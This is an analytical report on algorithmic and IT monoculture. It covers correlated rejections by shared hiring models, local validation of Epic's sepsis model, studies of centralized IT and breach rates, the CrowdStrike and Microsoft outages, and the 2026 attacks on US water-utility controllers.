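If two lenders each reject 10% of applicants and decide independently, 1% of applicants should be rejected by both. If 5% are rejected by both, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 5. A ratio of 1 means that people are rejected everywhere no more often than chance predicts. In 2023, Toups and colleagues reported homogeneous outcomes among machine learning systems already in use.

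The 2022 experiments tested whether sharing components makes models more likely to fail the same people. Sharing training data did, but sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. Homogenization was higher when developers trained only a new final layer on top of the foundation model than when they adjusted the whole model for each task. How institutions adapt a shared model can therefore affect how similar their decisions are.

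In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Creel and Hellman argue that one arbitrary rejection need not wrong anyone, because the next institution may decide differently. The moral problem arises when the same arbitrary rule governs a whole sector and shuts a person out of it. They find this objectionable even if the excluded people share no race, gender or other social group. Hedden and Raghavan describe a later version of the argument by Creel, in which excluded people can reasonably object if a cheap alternative would leave fewer people excluded, rather than just exclude different people. Creel suggests that firms add some randomness to their screening.

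Kim and colleagues used their language models' résumé ratings to estimate how many applicants might get no interviews. In their simulation, every firm has the same job description and interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and rejected the other 75%.

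The gap between 20% and 0.3% overstates the harm because it compares against firms that choose at random, regardless of whether applicants can do the job. Sensible employers would reject some of the same unsuitable people even without sharing a tool. Still, when firms used many different models, far more people were left without an interview than if the firms had chosen independently, as the models' agreement on wrong exam answers would suggest.

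Evidence from real applications supports the same conclusion. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The records came from pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants by how they play online games. On average, the company's models did not recommend 42% of applications, and employers probably rejected most of those. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If every application had an independent 42% chance of failing, that figure would be about 3%. Of the people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

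The employers mostly used different models, but they shared a vendor and relied on the same test result for each applicant. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application a person made for most of a year.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analyzed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had designed these applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, which makes employers agree more often even without a common vendor, so the comparison doesn't show that a single vendor causes the excess in the pymetrics data. Those data include no separate measure of ability, so we can't tell how many of the excess rejections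 were mistaken.

The company also ran 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 of the models recommended each applicant. People could therefore avoid exclusion by applying more widely. In a simulation where people applied for positions related to their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

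### Could a shared model leave applicants better off?

In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) object that this reasoning ignores the number of jobs. Suppose ten firms have 50 jobs each and 1,000 people apply to all of them. Whatever method the firms use, 500 people get jobs and 500 don't. A shared model changes which people get jobs, but not how many.

Sharing a model also changes which jobs people get. If every firm uses the same scores, the top 500 applicants get offers from all ten firms and can take the one they like best. If firms score separately, an applicant may score well enough at only one or two and has to choose from those. So when all firms share a model, the applicants who find work end up, on average, at firms they like better. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a second simulation, with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one job.

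A shared model also reduces the advantage of people who can send many applications. In that second simulation, when firms chose at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one. When all firms used one model, that person was only about twice as likely to find one.

Not every applicant gains when firms share a model. Peng and Garg show that when many firms score applicants independently, the strongest are almost certain to find work because at least one firm will recognize their ability, whereas a single shared model may underrate them at every firm. Firms also hire better people on average when they score separately, provided that very large scoring errors are rare. But accuracy can matter more than variety. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms hired the best people when they used the newest model from each of five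 companies, although those models were more alike than ones chosen at random.

Peng and Garg's result depends on assuming that all firms value the same qualities, that applicants' preferences are spread evenly across firms, and that separate scores have independent errors. They measure welfare by how much applicants like the firm that hires them, and they leave out the possibility that a shared model spreads a racial or social bias. Most importantly, they assume that the number of jobs is fixed and that firms always fill them.

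That last assumption makes sense for jobs and university places, but not for every decision. No other resident receives a disability benefit because a town wrongly refused it to someone, and no other patient gets better care because a hospital's software missed an infection. Hedden and Raghavan agree that if each firm accepted everyone above a fixed score, separate algorithms would accept more people than a shared one. The objection from exclusion is therefore stronger where institutions decide who qualifies than where they compete to fill a fixed number of places.

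Using different models helps people only if they can turn to a second institution. A bank's customer can try another bank, but a resident usually has to claim benefits from the town where they live. If 100 towns switch from one shared model to 100 different models that are equally accurate, about as many residents will receive wrong decisions as before, though the errors will affect different kinds of people in different towns. To give each resident a second chance, a town would have to send appeals to a person or model that did not make the first decision.

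### When separate operators check the same model

Hedden and Raghavan find the exclusion objection to monoculture less convincing than the objection that a shared model can prevent anyone from learning that it is wrong. If the model ranks a good candidate low and every firm follows it, nobody hires that person, so nobody sees how well they would have worked. When firms choose differently, some can hire people the others passed over and see how well they do.

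Operators that use the same model can also find its errors if each compares the model's output with what happened locally. In 2018 the medical records software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 a team led by Andrew Wong at the University of Michigan reported that the model performed poorly on the university health system's own patients. Several other health systems then reported checks of their own.

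These checks mostly used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined the outside studies and found 0.65. Results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across hospitals, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so a seller that tests at only a few sites can easily be misled.

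One suspected cause was that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alarm that follows the order may come too late to help. In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed several criticisms. Each hospital could adjust it using data from its own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version of the sepsis prediction model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). It did better than the original at all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The four systems still needed different settings.

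| Health system | AUROC | Score at which the alarm catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A central body that set the alarm at 37 everywhere would have missed more cases at Michigan, while a setting of 14 would have caused many more false alarms at Emory. The results may make the alarms look somewhat more accurate than they are, because hospitals were already using them, and an alarm can prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. The study did not measure whether the new version saved lives.

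To find the original model's weakness, the hospitals needed their own patient records and staff who could compare the scores with what happened to patients, but they did not need different software. This is better evidence for running hospitals independently than for having them use different software. Even for independence, the evidence is not conclusive, since a central health authority could have commissioned the same checks with more patients.

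Decentralization also slowed the response. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organizations still used the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan check, while 95 had moved to the new one. A central administrator could have replaced the original everywhere at once, but one who trusted Epic's figures might never have looked for a problem.

### Errors that no single operator can see

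An employer sees only the applications it receives, so it can't tell whether the applicants it rejects are also rejected everywhere else. Bommasani and colleagues could find out in their 2026 pymetrics study only because the vendor gave them records from all its customers. Their access ended in December 2025, and they warn that publishing critical results may discourage other companies from sharing data.

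Combined records can also hide disparities. US regulators may investigate if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all pymetrics positions, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from white applicants, a ratio of 90%. An earlier analysis by pymetrics had also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. But when Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. A check for joint failure therefore needs records that follow the same people across institutions and also show each institution's own results.

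### Who can run such a check?

Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. The four systems in their study were all large (MetroHealth alone recorded 103,818 visits in just over a year), and the paper has 16 authors. A hospital needs specialists to run such a test, but it doesn't have to belong to a famous university. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested the original model in two county emergency departments for *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), and some of the team came from the county health system's own data science department.

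Small operators may have too few cases to test a model, even if they have the staff. In the 2026 study, about 3.3% of visits involved sepsis. Suppose an alarm catches 60% of sepsis cases and a hospital wants to measure that share to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. It needs about 92 sepsis cases, or roughly 2,800 visits. To measure it to within 5 points, it needs about 11,300 visits. A hospital with 3,000 visits a year would need almost four years to reach that number, about as long as Epic took to replace the first version.

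A town that uses a model to assess benefit claims faces the same difficulty. If the model decides 3% of claims wrongly and an employee rechecks 20 of them by hand, the employee has a 54% chance of finding no errors. If 100 towns each recheck 20 claims and combine the results, they can expect to find about 60 errors among the 2,000 claims.

This works best if all the towns use the same model. If they divide equally among ten models, each model gets only 200 checks and about six errors, too few to show reliably which models are worse or which residents they fail. Using different models limits how many towns share an error, but makes each error harder to find. The towns would need ten times as many checks to learn as much about each model as they could about a single shared one.

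Each town also has a reason to leave the checking to others, as in Varian's best-shot model, because one good study of a shared model is useful to everyone who runs it. The sepsis results suggest that relying on someone else's study would be a mistake where local conditions differ. Michigan could have learned from a study at Emory that the new version works, but not that it needed to set its alarm threshold at less than half of Emory's.

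## Are centrally run systems breached less often, and how much fails with them?

Some universities run all their computing from one office, while others leave much of it to departments. Liu, Huang and Lucas studied 504 US institutions over four years and found fewer security breaches where IT decisions were centralized, according to Maryland Smith Research's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020). The benefit was larger at universities with widely varied software and vendors, and at public and research-intensive ones.

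The researchers attribute this mainly to skill and scale. A single department can rarely afford a security specialist, while a central office can hire one for the whole university. When one department finds a weakness, the central office can also warn the others and install a countermeasure everywhere. A university with many kinds of technology needs more specialized knowledge, so it gains more from sharing experts.

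Studies of companies agree that those with concentrated IT staff are breached less often, but disagree about whether companies with more varied IT are breached more or less often. Mohsin, Farokhnia Hamedani and Iyer (2025), in *Data Breach Risk of IT Heterogeneity and IT Centrality in Multi-Branch Corporations*, compared 456 US corporations and found that breaches were more likely in those with more varied applications and less likely in those that concentrated their IT staff. Both relationships were stronger in companies with more equipment.

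*When complexity Becomes Exposure* (Zarfsazi and Parekh, 2026) used data from 2020 to 2022 and found fewer breaches at firms with varied hardware, which it attributes to avoiding the failures of a monoculture. But complex software raised the risk of a breach more at these firms than at firms with less varied hardware. The two studies' results may differ because every extra application brings its own flaws and logins, whereas a second brand of computer running the same applications gives attackers fewer new ways in.

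More than 65% of US hospitals belong to multihospital groups. *Data Breaches in Multihospital Systems* (Tanriverdi, Kwon and Im, 2020) examined 446 of these groups from 2009 to 2017. Breaches were more common in groups with more complex services, partnerships and software, and less common where member hospitals had standardized their security tools. The team's later paper in *MIS Quarterly* looked at data platforms that serve a whole group. Tanriverdi argues in Gallaga's *‘Good Complexity’ Can Make Hospital Networks More Cybersecure* that these platforms reduce risk, even though they add technology, because they give structure to exchanges that staff had previously improvised.

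The most informative hospital study, *Three Essays on the Economics of Information Security* (Zhang, 2022), followed separate hospitals before and after they joined a health information exchange, a system through which healthcare providers share patient data. It compared the change in their breach rate with the change over the same period at hospitals outside an exchange. Joining lowered a hospital's chance of a breach by 1.7 percentage points, or 34%, which implies a fall from about 5% to 3.3%. Hacking and breaches of IT systems became less common, but breaches by insiders and physical breaches, such as stolen equipment, did not. We would expect this pattern if better technical security caused the improvement.

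The effect was larger where hospitals already had stronger security, and after states passed security laws for exchanges. *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?*, a later summary from the Fox School of Business, adds that members adopted more security software. These hospitals kept their own management, so the study is better evidence for common rules and shared connections than for central ownership. It measures each hospital's own breaches, so it doesn't show how many hospitals would be harmed if an attacker got into the exchange.

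In the US federal government, however, agencies spread over many locations or functions had fewer security incidents than concentrated ones. Pang and Tanriverdi (2017) found this in *Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government*, using the incidents in official security reports for 2012 to 2015. The paper suggests that attackers get more for their effort where information is in one place. In 2015, for example, the government's personnel office announced that intruders had taken sensitive data on more than 22 million people.

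Geographic spread is a poor measure of who controls the computers, however, since an agency with offices in every state can still run all its computers from Washington. Pang and Tanriverdi also found fewer breaches at agencies that moved old systems to the cloud, which often means handing them to a much larger central provider. The age of the technology mattered too, with each additional percentage point of IT spending on new systems instead of maintenance associated with 5% fewer incidents.

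### Why counting breaches favors central systems

Most of these studies measure whether an organization had a breach, or how many it had, but not how much of the organization each breach affected. That puts varied and decentralized organizations at a disadvantage in the comparison, even if they are as skilled at security as the others.

A hypothetical university has ten departments, and each system it uses has a 2% chance of a breach each year. Either all ten departments use one system, or each uses a different one and the breaches are independent.

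| | One system for all ten departments | Ten different systems |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one breach | 2% | 18.3% |
| Average number of departments breached | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that all ten are breached | 2% | Practically zero |

A study that records only whether the university had a breach would make the varied university look nine times as dangerous, although the average department is equally safe in both. It would not measure the one way in which the varied university is better off. The studies could therefore find fewer breaches under central control even if central staff were no more skilled than departmental staff.

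This objection doesn't invalidate the findings. Departments usually share a network and logins, so an intruder who starts in one may reach the others, and in that case the varied university really is more exposed. The objection also does little to weaken Zhang's result, which compares the same hospitals before and after they joined. It makes the federal finding more surprising, because dispersed agencies had fewer incidents even though the measure should make them look worse.

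A bigger obstacle is that the studies compare variety within single organizations, whose staff have to understand every product in use. Evidence that this kind of variety is harmful is of little use for judging towns that each run only one product but choose different ones.

Breach rates also don't show whether organizations fail together. If a flaw in one product let attackers into 20 universities in the same week, the university study would count 20 breaches, the same as for 20 unrelated break-ins over four years. To estimate how correlated the failures are, researchers would need the date and method of each breach and a list of the products each university used.

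### Which organizations centralize, and which report?

Organizations that centralize their IT differ from those that don't, which can skew a comparison of their breach rates. EDUCAUSE's *IT Centralization Patterns and CIO Reporting* counts an institution as highly centralized if its central office handles at least 75% of its IT. By that measure, 66% of institutions are highly centralized, compared with more than 80% of those that mainly award bachelor's or master's degrees. Teaching colleges are therefore overrepresented in the centralized group, and they might have fewer breaches simply because they have less research that anyone would want to steal.

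Statistical controls can remove some of this difference. The university study also found a larger benefit among research-intensive institutions, and the small colleges in the sample can't explain that result.

A university that fears an attack may be more likely to hire an outside security firm, which could make such firms look ineffective in a simple comparison. *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017), an earlier version of the university study, corrected for self-selection and found that universities that outsourced their security were less likely to have a breach. A breach can also prompt a university to centralize, so researchers who compare centralization and breaches in the same year may mistake a result of the breach for its cause.

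Breaches also have to be noticed before anyone can count them. Suppose that 5% of centralized organizations and 7% of decentralized ones have a breach in a given year. If a central security office notices 80% of breaches and separate departments notice only half, the recorded rates will be 4% and 3.5%, and the safer arrangement will look worse. This bias can't explain why centralized universities had fewer recorded breaches, but it might explain the federal result, because headquarters may not hear about everything that goes wrong in a distant field office.

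### One update, 8.5 million computers

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks, so the effects were disproportionately large.

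The update was a small file describing new patterns of attack. It required Falcon to check 21 values, but Falcon's own code supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it read memory past the end of the list. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error stops the whole computer. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it was also written as if there would be 21 values.

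CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many computers that had crashed could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so staff often had to restart them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, one computer at a time.

Thousands of separate operators ran these computers. Some had set Falcon to stay a version or two behind the newest, so that other customers would discover any defect first. But the setting applied only to the program, not to the files describing attacks, which went to everyone at once. Although the operators managed their computers independently, they couldn't use this setting to delay the files that caused the failure that day.

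CrowdStrike has since made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it, tested such files more thoroughly and begun to release them in stages. It also lets customers decide when to receive them. With those changes, a defect that crashes computers immediately should affect only the first small group to receive the file.

### The outages of November 2026

Releasing an update in stages helps less if the defect takes months to appear. Microsoft's hosted email failed for most users on November 12, 2026, because of a change that had been running worldwide since July. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) gives the duration as 23 hours and 50 minutes.

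Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a Windows defect in its gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them to the right service. The defect made a server stop responding under heavy load. Three ordinary conditions caused that load: maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from the meeting and messaging service Teams had moved to the email gateways, and North America was at its daily peak. Microsoft found no sign of an attack and says AI tools did not cause the faulty change.

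*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that testing missed the defect because Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The defect made parts of a program wait for one another, and the waiting got worse on machines with more cores. Having several kinds of hardware would have helped only if the tests had included the kind that failed.

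The service's protection against individual failures then spread the problem. When a server stopped responding, the system moved its traffic to servers that were still working but had the same defect. Nearly 14% of capacity was already out of use, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more than usual. Within two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding. If the last 20% shared normal traffic equally, each would carry five times its usual load, not counting users who kept trying to reconnect.

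Repairs were slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back, and the change was too old to reverse with the normal methods for recent updates. Engineers had to write a new update and restart each server both before and after installing it.

Organizations that ran their own email servers would probably have escaped the failure, because the defect affected a configuration that Microsoft used for its hosted email, not standard Windows. Even if independent servers had had the same defect, they would not have passed their traffic to one another, so one town's overloaded server would not have overloaded its neighbor's. Microsoft limited some of the damage in a similar way, by moving traffic for Teams and two file-sharing services off the failing gateways. Those services partly recovered before email did.

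The outage also affected tools that customers would normally use in an emergency. Microsoft reports that some administrators had trouble opening the control panel for their own accounts, and that a tool for removing dangerous emails after delivery worked more slowly because it lacked current information. *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that state and local governments lost email and, in some cases, Teams. A government that planned to use Teams when email failed depended on the same supplier for both. Criminals tried to exploit the confusion by setting up websites with misspelled names that installed malware.

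A day after Microsoft's outage began, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs across the United States for about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). A contractor had been installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. In NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford says a faulty fiber-optic line kept the router from configuring itself. The technician forced the change through, which flooded a backup copper line with signals and shut down the entire network.

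ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes the bad installation as the preliminary root cause. The contractor, L3Harris, instead emphasizes an incompatibility between two types of router that became worse after a recent change from copper to fiber. If L3Harris is right, using two types of router helped cause the failure. Having two types protects a country if one can fail while the other keeps working, but on a single connected network they also have to work together, and a fault in how they do so can stop both.

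Quinlan lists Workday, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and United Airlines among the other organizations that had disruptions that week, and reports that IT administration caused the problems, not attacks. The known causes at Microsoft and the FAA have nothing in common. Several failures in one week are therefore not enough to show correlation, particularly because journalists look harder for small outages just after a large one.

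### Hosted by Microsoft or run by the customer?

Two attacks on Microsoft products offer a closer comparison between central and separate administration, and they point in opposite directions.

In May and June 2023, a group Microsoft linked to China read email in accounts Microsoft hosted. The group had obtained a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems used to confirm that a user had logged in. The key let the group forge that confirmation without anyone's password. It was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for organizations' accounts too.

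The intruders entered mailboxes at 22 organizations and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the case, concluded that the key and the flaw together gave access to essentially any account on the service. The group was spying on selected people, so the number of victims understates how many accounts it could have reached.

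Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys after the manual process caused a major outage. That precaution against outages left the service open to another kind of joint failure, intrusion with an old key. The State Department discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft's own monitoring had missed, using detailed activity records that it paid extra for and a warning rule its staff had written. Its independent monitoring helped protect all of Microsoft's other customers.

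In July 2025, attackers broke into SharePoint servers, which organizations use to share documents. Only customers that ran the software themselves were vulnerable, and Microsoft's hosted version was safe. Microsoft had released a patch on July 8, but it was incomplete and attackers got around it, so Microsoft issued emergency updates about two weeks after the first patch. The security company Eye Security scanned more than 23,000 servers and found that attackers had entered over 400, including some belonging to governments.

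The attackers stole signing keys here as well, but each server had its own, so a stolen key opened only one organization's server. The attackers had to repeat the break-in for every victim, which slowed them down, but the same method kept working because all the servers ran the same product.

Repair was much easier in the central case. Once Microsoft stopped accepting the stolen key in 2023, the intruders could no longer use it against any customer. In 2025, each operator had to install the update, replace its server's keys and search for intruders who had already entered. An operator that installed the update but kept its old keys could remain exposed, because anyone who had stolen those keys could still use them.

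We can't tell from these two cases which arrangement is attacked more often, because both are well known because of how serious they were. But they show that an operator who runs their own copy of a common product can have the disadvantages of both arrangements, sharing a flaw with everyone else and having to fix it alone.

### Setting frequency against size

Pang and Tanriverdi cite research by Baskerville and colleagues that found that when organizations connect their IT systems more closely, attackers have fewer points of entry, but a successful attack can do more damage. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much less often the central system fails.

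Suppose a central provider had a breach rate of 3.3% a year and separate operators had a rate of 5%, the same advantage Zhang found for hospitals in an exchange. If harm is proportional to the number of operators breached, the central provider causes less expected harm, whatever the correlation between the separate operators' failures. If harm grows with the square of that number, as in the earlier break-even calculation, 100 separate operators cause less expected harm unless that correlation is above about 0.64.

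At that correlation, a breach at one operator would mean a 66% chance of a breach at any other in the same year. The SharePoint attacks spread far less widely than that, even though every victim used the same product. Attackers had entered fewer than 2% of the servers that Eye Security scanned, partly because they had to attack each one separately. A faulty update can come much closer to 66%, because the supplier delivers it to every customer automatically. Separate administration may therefore limit attacks on a shared product better than it limits a supplier's mistakes.

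Outages need a similar comparison. A town that lost its hosted email for 23 hours and 50 minutes was without it for 0.27% of the year. A town with its own server would have to keep it running more than 99.7% of the time to do better, and many small towns might not manage that. But separately run servers would usually fail on different days, so a town without email could ask a neighboring town to send messages for it.

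The evidence about how often central systems are breached also comes from much smaller bodies than the evidence about how much fails with them. A university's IT office serves one university, while Microsoft's hosted email serves customers around the world. The advantages that Liu and colleagues describe, such as being able to afford a specialist, may not require a provider nearly as large as Microsoft. A provider serving ten towns might have many of them.

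If ten such providers each served ten of the 100 towns and failed independently in 2% of years, expected harm under the square rule would be 23.6. At the same failure rate, it would be 200 for a single provider and about 6 for 100 separate towns. Ten providers would get about nine-tenths of the benefit of complete separation, and each town would still share specialists with nine others. But the providers would have to avoid relying on the same supplier. If all ten had used Microsoft's hosted email, most of their users in all 100 towns would probably have lost it on November 12.

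## Can small operators protect the systems they run?

Many small US towns run their own water systems, usually without a security specialist. Vicens (2026), in *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*, reports that attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on July 26 and 27, 2026.

In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, the attackers shut down the controls for the well and treatment plant. According to *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026), the city could temporarily supply only the water already in its tower, and it asked residents to use less. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in about two hours.

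On July 30 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water, issued a joint warning, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Utilities in at least seven states had reported attacks since July 27. On August 1 Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, according to AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* cites news reports of at least 12 affected states. In late August the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said attackers had targeted more than 100 Internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

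### What did the victims have in common?

The attackers targeted the controllers that run pumps and valves. The FBI had seen attacks on only two models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, both made by the American company Rockwell Automation. Many utilities had connected theirs to the Internet through cellular modems so that staff could check a distant water tower or pumping station without driving there.

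The attack took little skill. Anyone can search the Internet for exposed controllers, and some controllers accept commands without checking who sent them. The attackers changed a controller's network address, so that the utility's computers could no longer find it, and set a password the staff didn't know. The security company Forescout found no confirmation that the attackers had used a software flaw, and notes that they could have caused the reported effects without one. Some reports, including SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* (2026), pointed to a known flaw in Rockwell products, but that flaw affects a different family of controllers.

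Accounts differ on whether the controllers had passwords. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, describes default passwords that nobody had changed. *NO EXPLOIT REQUIRED*, by the pseudonymous analyst cyberwarrior76, argues that the controllers had no password, citing the FBI and EPA's description of attackers "turning on and setting passwords". But the agencies also wrote that attackers changed passwords, so some victims may have had a weak password and others none.

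The victims seem to have shared a product as well as a bad practice. On August 3 Forescout found 2,844 Rockwell controllers in the United States that anyone could reach over the Internet, and 1,874 of them (66%) were MicroLogix 1100s or 1400s. If attackers had picked from these at random, the chance that ten separate victims all had one of those two models would be about 1.5%. The attackers therefore probably chose these models or had a method that worked best on them. This estimate is rough, because the exposed controllers include some used in other industries, and water utilities may favor the MicroLogix.

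A utility that had exposed another brand of controller might therefore have escaped in July, but it could not count on escaping the next attack. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an FBI and CISA advisory about a campaign that began earlier, originally covered attacks on Rockwell equipment. Four days before the Minnesota attacks, the agencies added Siemens and Schneider Electric controllers to the advisory.

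The FBI and EPA said some victims also had similar network setups from outside companies. Small utilities often hire a company called an integrator to install their controls, and an integrator can save money by reusing one design for every customer. In cyberwarrior76's view, these repeated designs explain how attackers hit so many utilities so quickly. That is plausible, but the FBI and EPA did not say how many victims shared an integrator.

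Forescout's data is weak evidence of another shared supplier, a mobile carrier. Of the 22 exposed controllers in the affected cities, 19 were on the same carrier's network. But 15 of the 22 were in the city of Eagan and probably had a single owner, since they had neighboring network addresses and similar serial numbers. Only four of the other seven used that carrier.

### Who was responsible?

US intelligence officials thought Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a definite conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The United States and Iran had been in armed conflict since February. The FBI and EPA did not name a culprit.

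CSIS reports that CyberAv3ngers, a group that the US government links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, claimed responsibility, but McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reported on August 12 that the group had not. A claim would be weak evidence anyway, since Tenable notes that the group took credit for several attacks in Israel that researchers later concluded it had made up.

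There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI. OpenAI disclosed in 2024 that CyberAv3ngers had used ChatGPT to research targets and correct code in an earlier campaign, but investigators have not confirmed that the group carried out this one. An AI tool could have helped find exposed controllers, but ordinary search tools already do that.

### How much harm did residents suffer?

Most residents of the affected Minnesota cities probably noticed nothing, and there were no boil-water notices in the state. Minnesota counted a water system as affected if investigators confirmed malicious activity in its technology, even if the water never stopped. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, had trouble with equipment at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, but crews worked by hand and kept the water flowing normally. Maple Plain declared a local emergency to speed up its response.

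Some utilities in other states lost pressure or had flooding. Low pressure is dangerous because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so utilities may tell customers to boil their water as a precaution. The water authority in Clayton County, near Atlanta, did this for its 300,000 customers after pressure dropped, and restored service within hours. It said the intrusion may have caused or contributed to the problem.

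If the intrusion did cause it, one large utility accounted for much more disruption than all the Minnesota systems together. The four Minnesota cities that came forward have about 104,500 residents in total, but only Braham's 1,700 had to change how they used water. CISA nevertheless said none of the July attacks had caused significant disruption, presumably because the outages were short.

The changes to addresses and passwords that the FBI described don't explain why pumps stopped. A controller normally keeps running its program even when nobody can reach it. cyberwarrior76 suggests that attackers may have halted or altered the program, or that some utilities had designed their pumps to depend on messages from other sites. The FBI and EPA say at least one organization found altered programs at several sites. A town that only resets its passwords could keep running an attacker's program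 without knowing it. If its pumps depend on messages from other sites, a broken cable could also stop them.

Stored water and manual operation kept the damage small. Braham's water tower gave workers time to restart the pump before the taps ran dry. The FBI and EPA list the ability to switch to manual control among the factors that determined how badly each utility was affected, and recommend that utilities practice doing so.

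### Separate operators with the same weakness

The Minnesota systems had separate owners, budgets and staff, but their technology was not varied enough to make their failures independent. The state has more than 900 community water systems. If each had an independent 2% chance of a successful attack in a given year, we would expect about 0.1 attacks in an average two-day period, not 30.

Even so, the attackers reached only about 3% of the state's systems, as far as anyone knows. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told SecureWorld that attacks on single small utilities don't threaten the public broadly, because water infrastructure is distributed and varied. He is right that it is distributed, since stopping Braham's pump doesn't affect Plymouth's. Many utilities have the same controllers, but their protections vary. Some put the controllers behind a firewall, some set a password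 and some never connected them to the Internet. Any of these could have been enough to keep the attackers out.

Schneier made a similar point about computers that share an operating system. An integrator that repeats one design for every customer removes these differences.

A central operator for the whole state might have prevented these attacks by putting every controller behind a well-guarded gateway, but an intruder who got through it might have reached all 900 systems. An integrator can spread a flaw almost as widely, and it may not maintain the systems as a central operator would, because its contract may end once the equipment works. Federal cybersecurity rules for the water sector are voluntary, and cyberwarrior76 notes that integrators don't have to meet any security standard.

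### How large is the gap in staff and money?

The United States has more than 150,000 public water systems. More than 97% of them serve 10,000 people or fewer, by the EPA's count, which includes places such as schools and campgrounds with their own wells. Cavendish, Vermont, has two water and wastewater operators. One of them, Chris Hughes, told McLaughlin that he was the only door between the Iranians and the town's water. He also deals with storms, squirrels that chew through wires, and broken equipment.

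The best national figures cover larger utilities. Tenable cites an audit of 1,000 water systems that together serve 193 million people. The audit found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities in 97 of them, even though these systems have far more money than a small town. They serve an average of 193,000 people each, more than a hundred times the population of Braham.

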